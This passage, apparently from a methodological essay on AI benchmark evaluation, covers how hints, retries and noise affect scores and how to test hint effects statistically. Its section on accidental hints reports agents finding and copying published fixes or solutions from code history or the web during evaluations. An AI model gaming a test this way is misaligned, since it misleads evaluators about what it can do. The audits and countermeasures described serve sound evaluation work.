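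The names of these scores make it easy to compare the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues call the average success rate over three attempts "Pass@3 (Avg.)" and the share of targets reached in any of them "Pass@3 (Max)". Under the usual definition, the second is pass@3 and the first estimates pass@1. Comparing an unhinted "Max" with a hinted "Avg." would greatly underestimate the hint effect.

Longer reasoning can have a similar effect. On a sample of 300 CyberGym tasks at level 1, GPT-5 solved 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. This nearly threefold increase is about the same as GPT-4.1's improvement when it received the description. Other models gained much less from reasoning, so this result doesn't show that reasoning can generally replace hints. But because reasoning can affect scores this much, hinted and unhinted runs need the same reasoning setting, as well as the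 same number of steps and attempts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how differences in these settings can make results hard to compare. On competition tasks like those in Cybench, OpenAI ran each item 16 times and reported pass@12. On CVE-Bench, a benchmark of flaws in web applications, it ran each item three times and reported pass@1 to measure how consistently the model succeeds. Both choices are reasonable, but the two numbers can't be compared, because a model with a pass@1 of 10% on an item has a pass@12 of about 72%.

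OpenAI also says it calculated pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one run). If this means the best 12 of the 16 runs, an item counts as solved when any of the 16 succeeded, so the score is effectively pass@16.

Retries also affect how to interpret a failure. OpenAI ran sets of 30 or 16 trials on the cyber range. Zero successes in 30 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a user who made 12 attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The finding that the model never solved the range without solver code is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it sounds, especially if an attacker can easily retry.

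On CVE-Bench, OpenAI gave its models less help than the benchmark allows. It used the zero-day prompt, which describes the goal in general terms, instead of the one-day prompt, which also describes the flaw. It also withheld the applications' source code. GPT-5.3-Codex still scored 90%, and its predecessor GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. Because OpenAI states which prompt it used, readers can tell that the models had to find the flaw as well as exploit it.

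A task's environment can make the search easier even when the prompt contains no hints. OpenAI acknowledges that its cyber range has fewer irrelevant details and distractions than a real network, so a model can find the best route more easily. AgentCyberRange includes 113 decoy machines, which make this kind of search harder. Two scores obtained without hints may therefore reflect very different amounts of searching.

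### The useful level of help falls as systems improve

Zhang and colleagues found that BountyBench separated their agents better at the levels that gave more information. Without information, one agent found 12.5% of the flaws, and the other seven were tied at 5%, 2.5% or 0%. With the full report, the best and worst agents were 35 points apart. The researchers expect this to reverse as agents improve, because once most agents succeed with the full report, evaluators will need levels with less information to tell them apart.

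A hint that helps distinguish today's systems, which score near zero without it, can raise their successors' scores so close to 100% that they become hard to tell apart. Suppose a hint raises two systems' scores from 2% and 6% to 40% and 67%, widening the gap from 4 points to 27. If new versions of both score 40% and 67% without the hint, the same hint might raise them to 95% and 98%, shrinking the gap from 27 points to 3.

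The example assumes that the hint multiplies both systems' odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor, but real hints don't always do that. Some agents in AgentCyberRange gained more than others from the same information, and in Cybench the best model without guidance was not the best with it. So changing the hint level can alter the ranking as well as the spread of scores, as it did in the science and mathematics tests by Zhou and colleagues.

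Results since 2025 mostly fit the prediction. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench with the zero-day prompt, so the description in the one-day prompt could add at most 10 points and would do little to separate it from similar models. Even with the zero-day prompt, it scored only 3 points higher than its predecessor, or about one of the 34 items that OpenAI ran. When scores are this close without hints, removing hints no longer helps, and the evaluator needs harder items.

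AgentCyberRange provides such items. Without hints, the six systems tested scored between 3.0% and 16.1% in its web applications and between 5.7% and 31.7% in its company networks. These scores are low enough that hints can still show where agents get stuck, but in the networks, at least, the unhinted scores already separate the best system from the rest. The useful amount of help therefore depends on how hard the items are for the systems being tested. It falls over time on a fixed set of items and can rise again when evaluators introduce a harder set.

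The argument applies to comparing systems. If the question is what an attacker could do with a published patch, the test should include the patch even when every system succeeds with it, because a score near 100% answers that question.

A benchmark with several levels of help lets evaluators give less help as systems improve, without writing new items. When they move to a lower level, they should run at least one system at both levels. Otherwise, a newer model tested with less help may look weaker than an older model that had more.

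## When hints help, do nothing or lower scores

In the security benchmarks, more information mostly raised scores, although three models tested on Cybench each solved one fewer task with guidance. Tests in other fields show that it is hard to predict from a hint's content how much it will change scores, or even whether it will raise or lower them. Models can fail an item even when the prompt contains the answer. Nearly the same help can raise a model's score by 80 percentage points on one question and by only 6 on a harder one.

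### Being told the answer

In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) put answers into prompts to test whether models used them and disclosed that use. The first section set aside research on disclosure, but the accuracy scores are relevant here because a correct answer is the most complete hint an evaluator can give.

The researchers tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four sets of 100 problems: AIME (competition mathematics), GSM-Hard (difficult school-level word problems), MATH-500 (advanced mathematics) and UniADILR (logic). They set output randomness to its minimum and reported one accuracy figure per condition. The hint was an answer that the prompt either attributed to a respected professor or presented as restricted data someone had forgotten to delete. For mathematics problems, the professor's answer was either a number or an expression with two or four arithmetic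 operations that the model had to evaluate. The answer was wrong in half of the conditions.

| Answer in the prompt | GPT-4o, AIME | Gemini, AIME | GPT-4o, GSM-Hard | Gemini, GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 68.5% | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| Correct, professor, plain | 47.9% | 94.4% | 74.0% | 89.4% |
| Correct, professor, two operations | 25.5% | 75.3% | 70.0% | 84.0% |
| Correct, professor, four operations | 24.4% | 74.3% | 71.0% | 84.7% |
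| Correct, restricted data, plain | 70.8% | 92.5% | 77.0% | 87.1% |
| Wrong, professor, plain | 18.9% | 62.9% | 72.7% | 44.9% |
| Wrong, professor, two operations | 11.3% | 58.6% | 52.0% | 31.3% |
| Wrong, professor, four operations | 16.9% | 54.7% | 40.0% | 29.8% |
| Wrong, restricted data, plain | 10.0% | 61.1% | 68.0% | 73.9% |

Hints that gave the correct answer raised accuracy in every condition, usually most where the model scored low without them. On the logic problems, Gemini rose from 41% to 77% with the professor's answer and to 87% with the restricted data. On MATH-500, where it already scored 92%, the four-operation expression added 0.2 points.

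Even so, GPT-4o got more than half of the AIME problems wrong when the professor had told it the correct answer. The prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step, and the model presumably often gave its own result instead. Presenting the same answer as restricted data raised its score by another 23 points. Giving the answer as an expression to evaluate cut the gain from 30 points to 8 or less, though working out a few operations is trivial compared with solving an AIME problem. The hint effect therefore depends on whether the model treats the hint as reliable and identifies its purpose, as well as on the information in it.

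Gemini's 24-point gain on AIME in the table is partly an artefact of how the researchers calculated accuracy, because they counted only replies in the required format. Gemini gave 73 such replies without a hint and 53 with the restricted data, so its 68.5% accuracy represents 50 correct answers and its 92.5% represents 49. If malformed replies count as failures, the gain disappears. GPT-4o's gain in the same condition remains, since its correct answers rose from 17 to 68. Evaluators should use the same denominator for hinted and unhinted runs, or at least report how many replies they left out of each.

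Hints can contain accidental mistakes, especially when a model writes them. On GSM-Hard, a wrong four-operation expression lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 68% to 40% and Gemini's from 68% to 30%. A plain wrong number from the professor did not lower GPT-4o's accuracy. Perhaps a model can easily compare a plain number with its own result, whereas an expression looks like part of the working. On MATH-500, by contrast, no wrong answer lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by more than about 3 points. An evaluator who doesn't check the hints could therefore mistake an error in a hint for a weakness in the model, and a model that resists wrong hints on one set of problems may not resist them on another.

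### When the plan wasn't what was missing

The next most complete hint is a full method. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

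Shojaee and colleagues asked reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size. The models began to fail at about eight disks, and with more disks their accuracy dropped to almost zero. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. The same thing happened with Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of counters on a line must swap places.

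The researchers report these results in a chart and give no numbers in the text. With 25 samples per condition, chance alone could separate two scores near 50% by up to about 28 points. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm did not keep the models from failing, but it could have missed a modest benefit.

Shojaee and colleagues find the result surprising because following a method should take much less computation than discovering one. They conclude that reasoning models are poor at carrying out logical steps. Alternatively, the hint may have given the models almost no new information. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models, again including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. It reports very high accuracy but gives no exact figure, and it describes the testing as preliminary. If that result holds up, these models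 could already produce the algorithm but struggled to write out hundreds of moves without an error.

Even rare slips can make a long solution likely to fail. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the 31 moves for five disks 73% of the time, but the 255 moves for eight disks only 8% of the time. Reminding it of the algorithm changes neither figure unless the reminder also makes individual moves more reliable. Real errors are less regular. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, but its first error with 12 disks came before move 50.

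*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* also attributes the failures to the required format, because a full list of moves can exceed the model's maximum reply length. This is certainly true at 15 disks, where the solution has 32,767 moves and the limit of 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) leaves fewer than two tokens per move. But the eight-disk solution has only 255 moves, which fit easily, so the limit doesn't explain why the models began to fail there. It is an even weaker explanation for the failures in Checker Jumping, where n counters of each colour need only (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 120 for ten of each.

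Shorter replies would make a fairer test of the hint. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce only the next few moves in each reply, starting from the position it had reached. Running that version with and without the algorithm would show whether the hint helps when no reply has to be long.

Before supplying a plan, an evaluator can also ask the system for its own in a separate run. If that plan is already right, the hint effect will probably be close to zero, which is weak evidence about whether the system can plan. Help with carrying out the plan, such as a tool that checks each move, would better test why the system fails.

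### Following someone else's solution

Agents in *InnovatorBench* did worse on data tasks when they had the reference solution. The researchers ran this comparison only with Claude Sonnet 4, on all 20 tasks. The agent's average score fell from 24.0 without the solution to 13.9 with it, on a scale where 0 corresponds to a simple baseline and about 80 to the reference solution.

| Domain | Tasks | Average without hint | Average with hint | Tasks that rose | Tasks that fell | Zero both times |
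|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data construction | 4 | 25.5 | 15.2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Data filtering | 3 | 30.9 | 16.9 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Data augmentation | 5 | 22.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Loss design | 3 | 13.0 | 22.7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward design | 2 | 11.6 | 15.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harness construction | 3 | 36.6 | 21.0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

According to the researchers, the solution helps in loss and reward design because the agent doesn't have to work out for itself the formula or scoring rule that guides a model's training. In the data tasks, copying the solution leads to the coding errors described earlier, whereas the agent does reasonably well with a simple method of its own.

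A hint could plausibly lower scores this way, by steering the agent from a method it can manage to one it can't. But the evidence that the hint's effect differs between domains is weak. Loss and reward design together have only five tasks, and two of those scored zero with and without the hint. Most of the gain in loss design comes from one task, which rose from 4.5 to 29.4. In data filtering, two of the three tasks improved with the hint, and the average fell only because the third dropped by 52 points. The explanation also doesn't cover harness construction, where all three scores fell.

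Across the whole benchmark, scores rose on six tasks, fell on nine and stayed at zero on five. If the hint had no effect and each of the 15 changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 60% of the time.

Two tasks account for two thirds of the fall in the overall average. In one, the agent had to choose 800 good training problems from 10,000, and its score fell from 81.4 to 29.5. In the other, it had to create training data about people's changing mental states, and its score fell from 86.3 to 5.0. The agent had beaten the reference solution by itself only on these two tasks, so copying that solution could hardly have helped.

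But scores that high may also have been lucky. GPT-5, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2 all scored 5 or less on both tasks without hints, which suggests that results on these tasks tend to be very good or very bad. The hinted run on mental states lasted 40 minutes, while the unhinted one lasted five and a half hours, so a single early failure might explain the whole drop. Several more runs of both tasks in each condition would show whether the hint caused it.

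### Help that fixed one mistake and caused another

Smaller hints can also have large effects. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes Kamiwaza AI's test of 35 model configurations on office tasks. Two of the test's database questions each have a standard and an easier version. Most models answered each version 240 times, in eight rounds of 30 variants with different data.

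The first question asks how many orders above a certain amount came from customers in a certain region. Roig looked at how Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B failed on it. The models guessed the database's structure instead of checking it, and made wrong assumptions about the values in one column. The easier version therefore tells the model to examine the structure first and renames the cryptic column `LOC_CD` to `REGION`. It also sets the order amount, which varied in the standard version, to 20,000.

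The average score rose from 19.6 to 29.3 out of 30. Qwen3 14B, used without its reasoning mode, went from 47 to 240 correct answers in 240 runs. By the definitions in the first section, the new column name is a hint, while the advice to look at the structure first is closer to elicitation because it would apply to any database question.

It's not clear which change helped, because Roig didn't test them separately. Results on another question in the benchmark suggest that the column name mattered a lot, at least for Qwen3 14B. That question asks for the revenue from one product category in one region. Its database has readable column names, and its prompt gives no advice. Qwen3 14B answered it correctly in all 240 runs.

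The second question asks for six facts from the database at once. Its easier version again includes the advice and the new column name, but leaves the order amounts variable. Models had been treating a legitimate zero as a sign of a faulty query, so it also adds a note that the answer is zero for any company not in the database.

| Model | Standard version | Easier version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
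| Average of all models | 19.5% | 24.4% | +5.0 |
| Qwen3 14B, without reasoning | 0.4% | 6.3% | +5.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.3% | 43.3% | −5.0 |
| Qwen3 235B, original release | 45.8% | 55.0% | +9.2 |
| Qwen3 235B, July 2025 release, compressed | 75.4% | 71.7% | −3.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, July 2025 release, first test | 71.7% | 56.3% | −15.4 |
| Qwen3 235B, July 2025 release, second test | 67.9% | 58.8% | −9.2 |

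Some of these changes are small enough to be chance, including those for Maverick and the compressed version of Qwen3 235B. The drop for the uncompressed July release is too large to be chance. Across its two tests, correct answers fell from 335 in 480 runs of the standard version to 276 in 480 runs of the easier one, or by 12 percentage points. The original release of the same model improved, so the same help can raise one model's score and lower that of a closely related model, a difference that the average for all models doesn't show.

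Roig traced the drop to two changes in behaviour. In the standard version, the model usually copied values such as "active" exactly from the question. With the help, it more often capitalised them, as if following a database convention, and so searched for values that weren't in the database. Roig puts the increase in such errors at 13 to 16%. If these are percentage points, they are enough to explain the entire drop.

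The new note, which says that missing data can mean zero, may have made matters worse. A search for "Active" finds nothing in a column that contains only "active", and a model that has just read the note might accept the empty result. Running the question without the note would test this.

In the easier version, the model also never looked at actual values in the database before relying on its assumptions. It looked at some of them in 15 of 480 runs of the standard version, and 14 of those runs (93%) succeeded. The ready-made procedure seems to have replaced this useful check, but the check was too rare to explain much of the drop. Even if all 14 successful runs would have failed without it, that would account for only 3 points of the 12-point drop.

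For an evaluator, the capitalisation errors are the more important finding, because the final scores alone would not have revealed them. Someone who saw only the drop from 70% to 57% might have concluded that the model was bad at following advice. To find the cause, an evaluator had to read the failed runs in which the model had the help as closely as Roig had read the failures that inspired it.

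## Writing hints and running the comparison

A hint's effect is hard to predict, so evaluators have to measure it by running the same items with and without the hint. Most of the work is making sure that only the hint can explain the difference in scores.

### Setting aside development items

Before writing any hints, evaluators should divide the items into a development set, on which they can try prompts and hints as often as they like, and a test set, which they don't use until the final runs. If they adjust a prompt based on its test-set score, they will keep wording that did well there partly by luck.

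In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026), a researcher deliberately reworded one prompt until GPT-4.1 solved 80% of ten planning problems, and another until it solved only 30%. The better prompt tells the model to imagine narrating a story, while the worse one simply asks for a step-by-step plan, so it would be hard to guess from the wording which did better. Part of the gap may be luck. Even if the true success rate were 50% with every wording, the best of 20 wordings would solve at least eight of the ten problems about two-thirds of the time.

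This can happen without any intent to mislead. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tests embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, on a range of plausible prompts. Most models' published scores were above their median score across those prompts. The developers may have reported scores from the prompt that worked best during development.

The risk is greater with hints, because an evaluator can add information as well as change the wording. Suppose an agent fails a test item, and the evaluator reads the run, adds a sentence to the hint and repeats this until the agent succeeds. Each round moves the hint closer to the answer and gives the agent another attempt. The agent would probably score lower on new items.

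A development set prevents this, but a small one doesn't reliably show which hint or prompt is better. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, then differed by ten items (8.34 percentage points) on 120 new ones. The test set also shows whether a prompt has been tuned too closely to the development questions. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) held back 20% of each set of medical questions while prompts were being developed. GPT-4 did slightly better on those questions than on the rest, so the prompts evidently weren't tailored to the questions the researchers had seen.

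### Writing the hints

Evaluators should write all the hints by one rule, such as "one sentence naming the file that the reference correction changes". The rule should fix the kind of information, the approximate length and the position in the prompt. Evaluators should write a hint for every test item, including those the system would probably solve anyway, before seeing how it fails on any of them. If the hints are meant to address a particular weakness, evaluators can look for it in the development runs before writing the rule.

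A second person should then check each hint against the reference solution, because a mistake in a hint can lower the score. The reviewer should also try to write the answer using only the hint. If that works, the hint contains the answer and should be assigned the highest hint level or dropped. Text that clarifies the success condition, as part of the Memphis notes did, should go into the task statement for runs both with and without hints.

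### Keeping everything else the same

The runs with and without hints need the same items, model version, harness, reasoning setting, budget, number of attempts and scoring. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, reports that changing only the harness makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems.

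Extra attempts can matter even more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that an agent based on DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the same problems on a first attempt and 52.9% within five. If an evaluator allowed five attempts with a hint and one without, a useless hint would appear to raise the score by 18.5 percentage points.

Epoch AI also found that the same open model scores differently depending on which company hosts it, partly because some hosts reject requests or cut replies short. These faults come and go, so alternating hinted and unhinted runs is safer than finishing one condition before starting the other.

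A hint also makes the prompt longer and may change how the system treats the rest of it, regardless of what the hint says. To separate this effect from that of the hint's information, evaluators can add a third condition that replaces the hint with a true but useless text of equal length. In the date-counting task, "The program gets some leap years wrong" could be matched with "The program belongs to a small company". The hinted score minus the neutral score then measures the effect of the information, and the neutral score minus the unhinted score measures the effect of the extra text. Evaluators still need the unhinted condition because the neutral text might distract the system and make the hint look more useful than it is.

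Vogelaar, Sweijen and Resing (2019) used a similar control in *Gifted and Average-Ability Children’s Potential for Solving Analogy Items*. While some children trained on analogies, the others spent about the same amount of time on mazes and dot-to-dot puzzles.

### Finding the noise floor

Scores change even when the prompt stays the same. In one condition of *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, a simulated user gives feedback only after the agent's first attempt has failed. The first attempts should therefore be the same with and without that user, but the first-attempt result switched between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%).

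This happened at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's output. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified, half of them at temperature zero, and ran each one ten times. Each configuration's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Temperature zero did not reduce the variation, and in one harness it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Evaluators should therefore keep the temperature they want to test and repeat the runs.

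An overall score can stay nearly constant across runs while results on individual items change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet half of the cases passed in some runs and failed in others. A single item that fails without a hint and passes with it is therefore very weak evidence that the hint helped.

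The simplest way to find the noise floor is to repeat the unhinted condition several times and calculate the standard deviation of its scores. If that is 1.5 points, the difference between one hinted and one unhinted run has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), and a gap of up to 4 points could easily be noise. Detecting small effects takes many repeats. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis of the SWE-bench Verified runs in which a 2-point gain took about 9 runs to detect and a 1-point gain took about 36.

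To save money, *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each baseline three times and used the variation between those runs to judge most of its single runs. This assumes that changing the agent doesn't change how much results vary, which the paper checked by repeating nine of the other conditions. The assumption is riskier with hints, because results vary little when nearly every item fails and much more when about half succeed. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the variation, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the measured one.

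### How many items?

When each item has one run per condition, the usual test is McNemar's. It uses only the items whose result differs between conditions. If b items succeed only with the hint and c succeed only without it, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level, meaning a hint with no effect would produce such a value about 5% of the time.

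To plan the test, an evaluator needs the expected hint effect, d, and the share of items whose result will differ, p. The *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses a formula that Connor published in 1987. For the 5% level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d), the number of items is

n = (1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − d²))² / d².

Suppose a model solves 15% of items only with the hint and 5% only without it. Then p is 0.20 and d is 0.10, and the formula gives about 155 items. A typical result would be 23 items solved only with the hint and 8 only without it, for a z of 2.7. On a benchmark of 40 items, the size of Cybench, the same percentages would give 6 and 2, for a z of 1.4, which could easily be chance.

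The 5% of items solved only without the hint don't show that the hint did harm. With as much noise as in *WatchPoint*, about 6% of items would change in each direction even if the hint did nothing. Repeated unhinted runs measure this noise, which helps evaluators choose a realistic p (the share of items whose result changes) before the main test. If 25% of items were solved only with the hint and 15% only without it, the effect would still be 10 points, but p would rise from 0.20 to 0.40, and detecting the effect would take about 312 items instead of 155. If p stayed at 0.20 but the effect were 5 points, it would take about 626 items.

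Using the same items in both conditions makes the test much more sensitive. If the system in the first example solves 30% of items without the hint, an evaluator using different items in each condition would need about 356 in each. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a similar benefit in 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, where the paired design needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items.

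Kotawala also warns that common calculators make it easy to choose too small a sample. People multiply the sample size for two separate groups by one minus the correlation between the paired results. With three of the five tools and formulas he compared, this gives about half the number of items needed, for instance 515 instead of 1,028.

The "exact" version of McNemar's test is popular, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026) used it to compare two language models on Yiddish. But Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against it because it misses too many real effects. They prefer the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's two-sided p-value. In one medical study, seven children changed in one direction and one in the other, which gives a p-value of 0.070 with the exact test and 0.039 with the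 mid-p version. The mid-p version's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they examined. They also accept the z formula above, which exceeds that rate fairly often but only slightly.

If each item has several runs per condition, the evaluator should calculate the difference between the item's two success rates and treat it as a single observation. The standard error of the hint effect is then the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n, where n is the number of items. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that repeated answers to one question are not independent, so 100 items with ten runs each don't count as 1,000 items. Related items cause the same problem. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this tripled the standard error.

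Repeated runs are still worth doing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that in an unpaired comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores must typically differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing the results reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

### Stating the size of a hint

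A hint that identifies one of N equally likely options has a size of log₂ N bits, where each bit halves the number of options left. Identifying one file out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and identifying one of the nearly 390,000 lines in a typical CyberGym program takes almost 19.

This figure also limits how much the hint can save, because a user without it could run the system once for each option, at up to N times the cost. At $2 a run, trying 1,000 files (a 10-bit hint) would cost at most $2,000, while trying every line (a 19-bit hint) would cost about $780,000. A determined user could therefore manage without the 10-bit hint but might not be able to afford the runs needed to replace the 19-bit one.

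This works only if the user can tell which run succeeded, as with the weakness class in BountyBench. Even a check that wrongly accepts 1% of failures would produce about ten false successes in 1,000 runs. If the options aren't equally likely, the hint's size is log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the chance of the correct option before the hint is given. If an expert would already suspect the correct file with a probability of one in four, naming it gives only 2 bits.

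The number of bits in a hint measures how much it narrows the search, but doesn't show how much the score will rise. Nobody can list the alternatives to a plan or a guiding question, so evaluators can't calculate bits for these hints. They should instead publish the hint's text and say what kind of information it contains.

### Scoring the least help needed

Educational psychologists often use graduated prompts to measure how much help someone needs. Vogelaar and colleagues used them with 7- and 8-year-olds solving geometric analogies. After each wrong answer during training, the child received the next prompt in a fixed series. The first two prompts were general, the next three dealt with the particular puzzle, and the last was a step-by-step demonstration of the answer. The researchers based the series on an analysis of the steps needed to solve an analogy, and the adults who gave the prompts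 followed a strict protocol. Gifted children needed fewer prompts than the others, although both groups' test scores improved by similar amounts.

An AI evaluation can use the same idea and score each item by the lowest hint level at which the system solves it. *Integrating Curriculum-Based Dynamic Assessment in Computerized Adaptive Testing* describes a finer score for reading tests. Each kind of help has a value, and pupils who need higher-valued help get lower scores.

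Unlike a child, a model can start each hint level with no memory of the previous one. But each level is also another attempt, so a system with a 30% chance of success at each of six levels would solve 88% of items by the sixth, even if the hints did nothing. Evaluators can avoid counting these extra attempts as an effect of the hints by running every level the same number of times and recording the lowest level at which at least half of the runs succeed. They should run the levels above that one too, because more help sometimes lowers scores.

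### Accidental hints

An unhinted run may contain unintended hints. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, searched its old test logs for them. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent gets information that improperly reveals the solution.

SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable because its items are real bugs that programmers have since fixed. The agent gets the code as it was before the fix, but the change history that comes with it can include later changes. Other users of the benchmark had noticed agents searching this history. CAISI then found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes in some of its runs. In one, it searched for a number from the tests and found a later change to the tests for the same problem. It never viewed the official fix,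 so what it found was at most a hint.

Other leaks revealed more. On two tasks, OpenAI's o3 found a newer version of the code online and used it to write its fix. On Cybench, GPT-5 found published solutions online in three instances, and o3 did so in one. CAISI had also left the answer to a Cybench task in a configuration file that agents could open. Evaluators who store hints or reference solutions beside their items should check that agents can't open those files.

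Hamin and Edelman estimate that at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified succeeded through solution contamination. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports far higher rates in a 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.8. The model found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word in 57% of runs, and extracted it from the code's history in 9%. The two audits cover different models, so they don't show how fast the problem is growing, but evaluators can't assume it is still rare.

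Accidental hints, such as a solution the agent can look up, distort the comparison even when both conditions contain them. The agent needs the deliberate hint less, so the unhinted score is too high and the measured effect of the hint is too small.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends removing the history and leftover files that reveal the solution. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and, in security tests, allows agents only to install software and visit approved sites. Its prompts also include a block of rules, without hints, that states what agents may not look up. Reading the runs is still necessary, and CAISI uses several AI models to search them and people to check what the models flag. The models searched more reliably when they had the intended solution for comparison.

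Evaluators can measure the effect of an accidental hint the same way as that of a deliberate one, by running the items with and without access to it. NIST's *Background* to the investigation describes such a test by the company Scale AI, in which blocking a site that hosted many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%. Some of that drop could come from losing legitimate information, so the evaluator would still have to read the runs to see what the agents had used.

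## Reading gaps between easy and hard tasks when hints were given

Many evaluations divide their items into an easy group and a hard group and report a success rate for each. The *easy–hard gap* is the success rate on easy items minus the rate on hard ones, and readers usually take it to show how much task difficulty lowers a system's performance. Hints can narrow this gap, widen it or produce all of it, depending on which runs included them.

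### Three kinds of gap

Sometimes the "easy" and "hard" tasks are the same items with different amounts of help. *CORE-Bench*, by Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The agent answers questions about the results, such as how accurate a neural network was at a certain point in its training. The test set has 45 papers, and each appears at three difficulty levels with identical questions.

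| Level | What the agent gets | What it still has to do | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The complete output of a successful run | Find the answers in the output | 60.0% | 44.4% |
| Medium | A Dockerfile (a recipe for building the right software environment) and instructions for using it | Run the code and find the answers | 57.8% | 32.6% |
| Hard | Only the code, the data and the README file | Install the right software, work out the command, run the code and find the answers | 21.5% | 16.3% |

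The scores are averages over three runs with CORE-Agent, a harness that Siegel and colleagues adapted to the benchmark. GPT-4o's gap between Easy and Hard is 38.5 points. The papers, questions and grading are the same at both levels, so this gap is a hint effect. It measures how much the finished output helps the agent. It doesn't show how much worse GPT-4o does on complicated papers than on simple ones, although someone who sees only "60% on easy tasks, 21% on hard ones" would probably read it that way.

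Accidental hints can shrink the gap between easy and hard tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that 20 of the 45 Hard tasks allowed shortcuts. They looked in particular for tasks in which the agent could read the answer from results already stored in the files. An agent that finds those results is in effect doing the Easy task. After they corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added new ones, the best agent solved all 39 tasks in the new version, so the extra help at the Medium and Easy levels could not raise its score.

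In other evaluations, the easy and hard groups contain different items, and only one group has hints. The score gap then reflects both the difference in difficulty and the effect of the hints. These are difficult to separate because people rarely assign hints at random. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a similar problem with "self-hints", passages of guidance that a model writes for itself. Attempts with a self-hint scored higher on average than attempts without one. But on the 45 problems where both kinds of attempt occurred, most of the advantage disappeared, and the main model scored only 0.16 points higher with a self-hint (95% interval 0.01 to 0.34). Self-hints were most common on problems of medium difficulty, so the original comparison was largely between different problems.

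Finally, both the easy and the hard tasks can come with hints. At CORE-Bench's Easy level, where the agent is given the output of code that has already been run, GPT-4o correctly answered 88% of the questions about written results but only 59% of those about figures. The 29-point gap shows that figures are harder to read than written results when the agent has the output. If the agent had to run the code itself, both rates would probably fall, but these two numbers can't show whether the gap would grow or shrink.

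### Why an equal hint still changes the gap

One might expect the gap to stay the same if both groups get equally good hints. A simple model from educational testing shows why it usually doesn't. The model gives the probability of success as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the system succeeds half the time. Bolsinova, Deonovic and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement of Ability in Adaptive Learning and Assessment Systems*, use a version with one more number per item, for how sharply success rises with ability.

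Suppose a system has ability θ = 0, an easy item has difficulty b = −1 and a hard item has b = 2. The system solves the easy item 73% of the time and the hard item 12% of the time. Now suppose a hint lowers an item's difficulty by 2 units.

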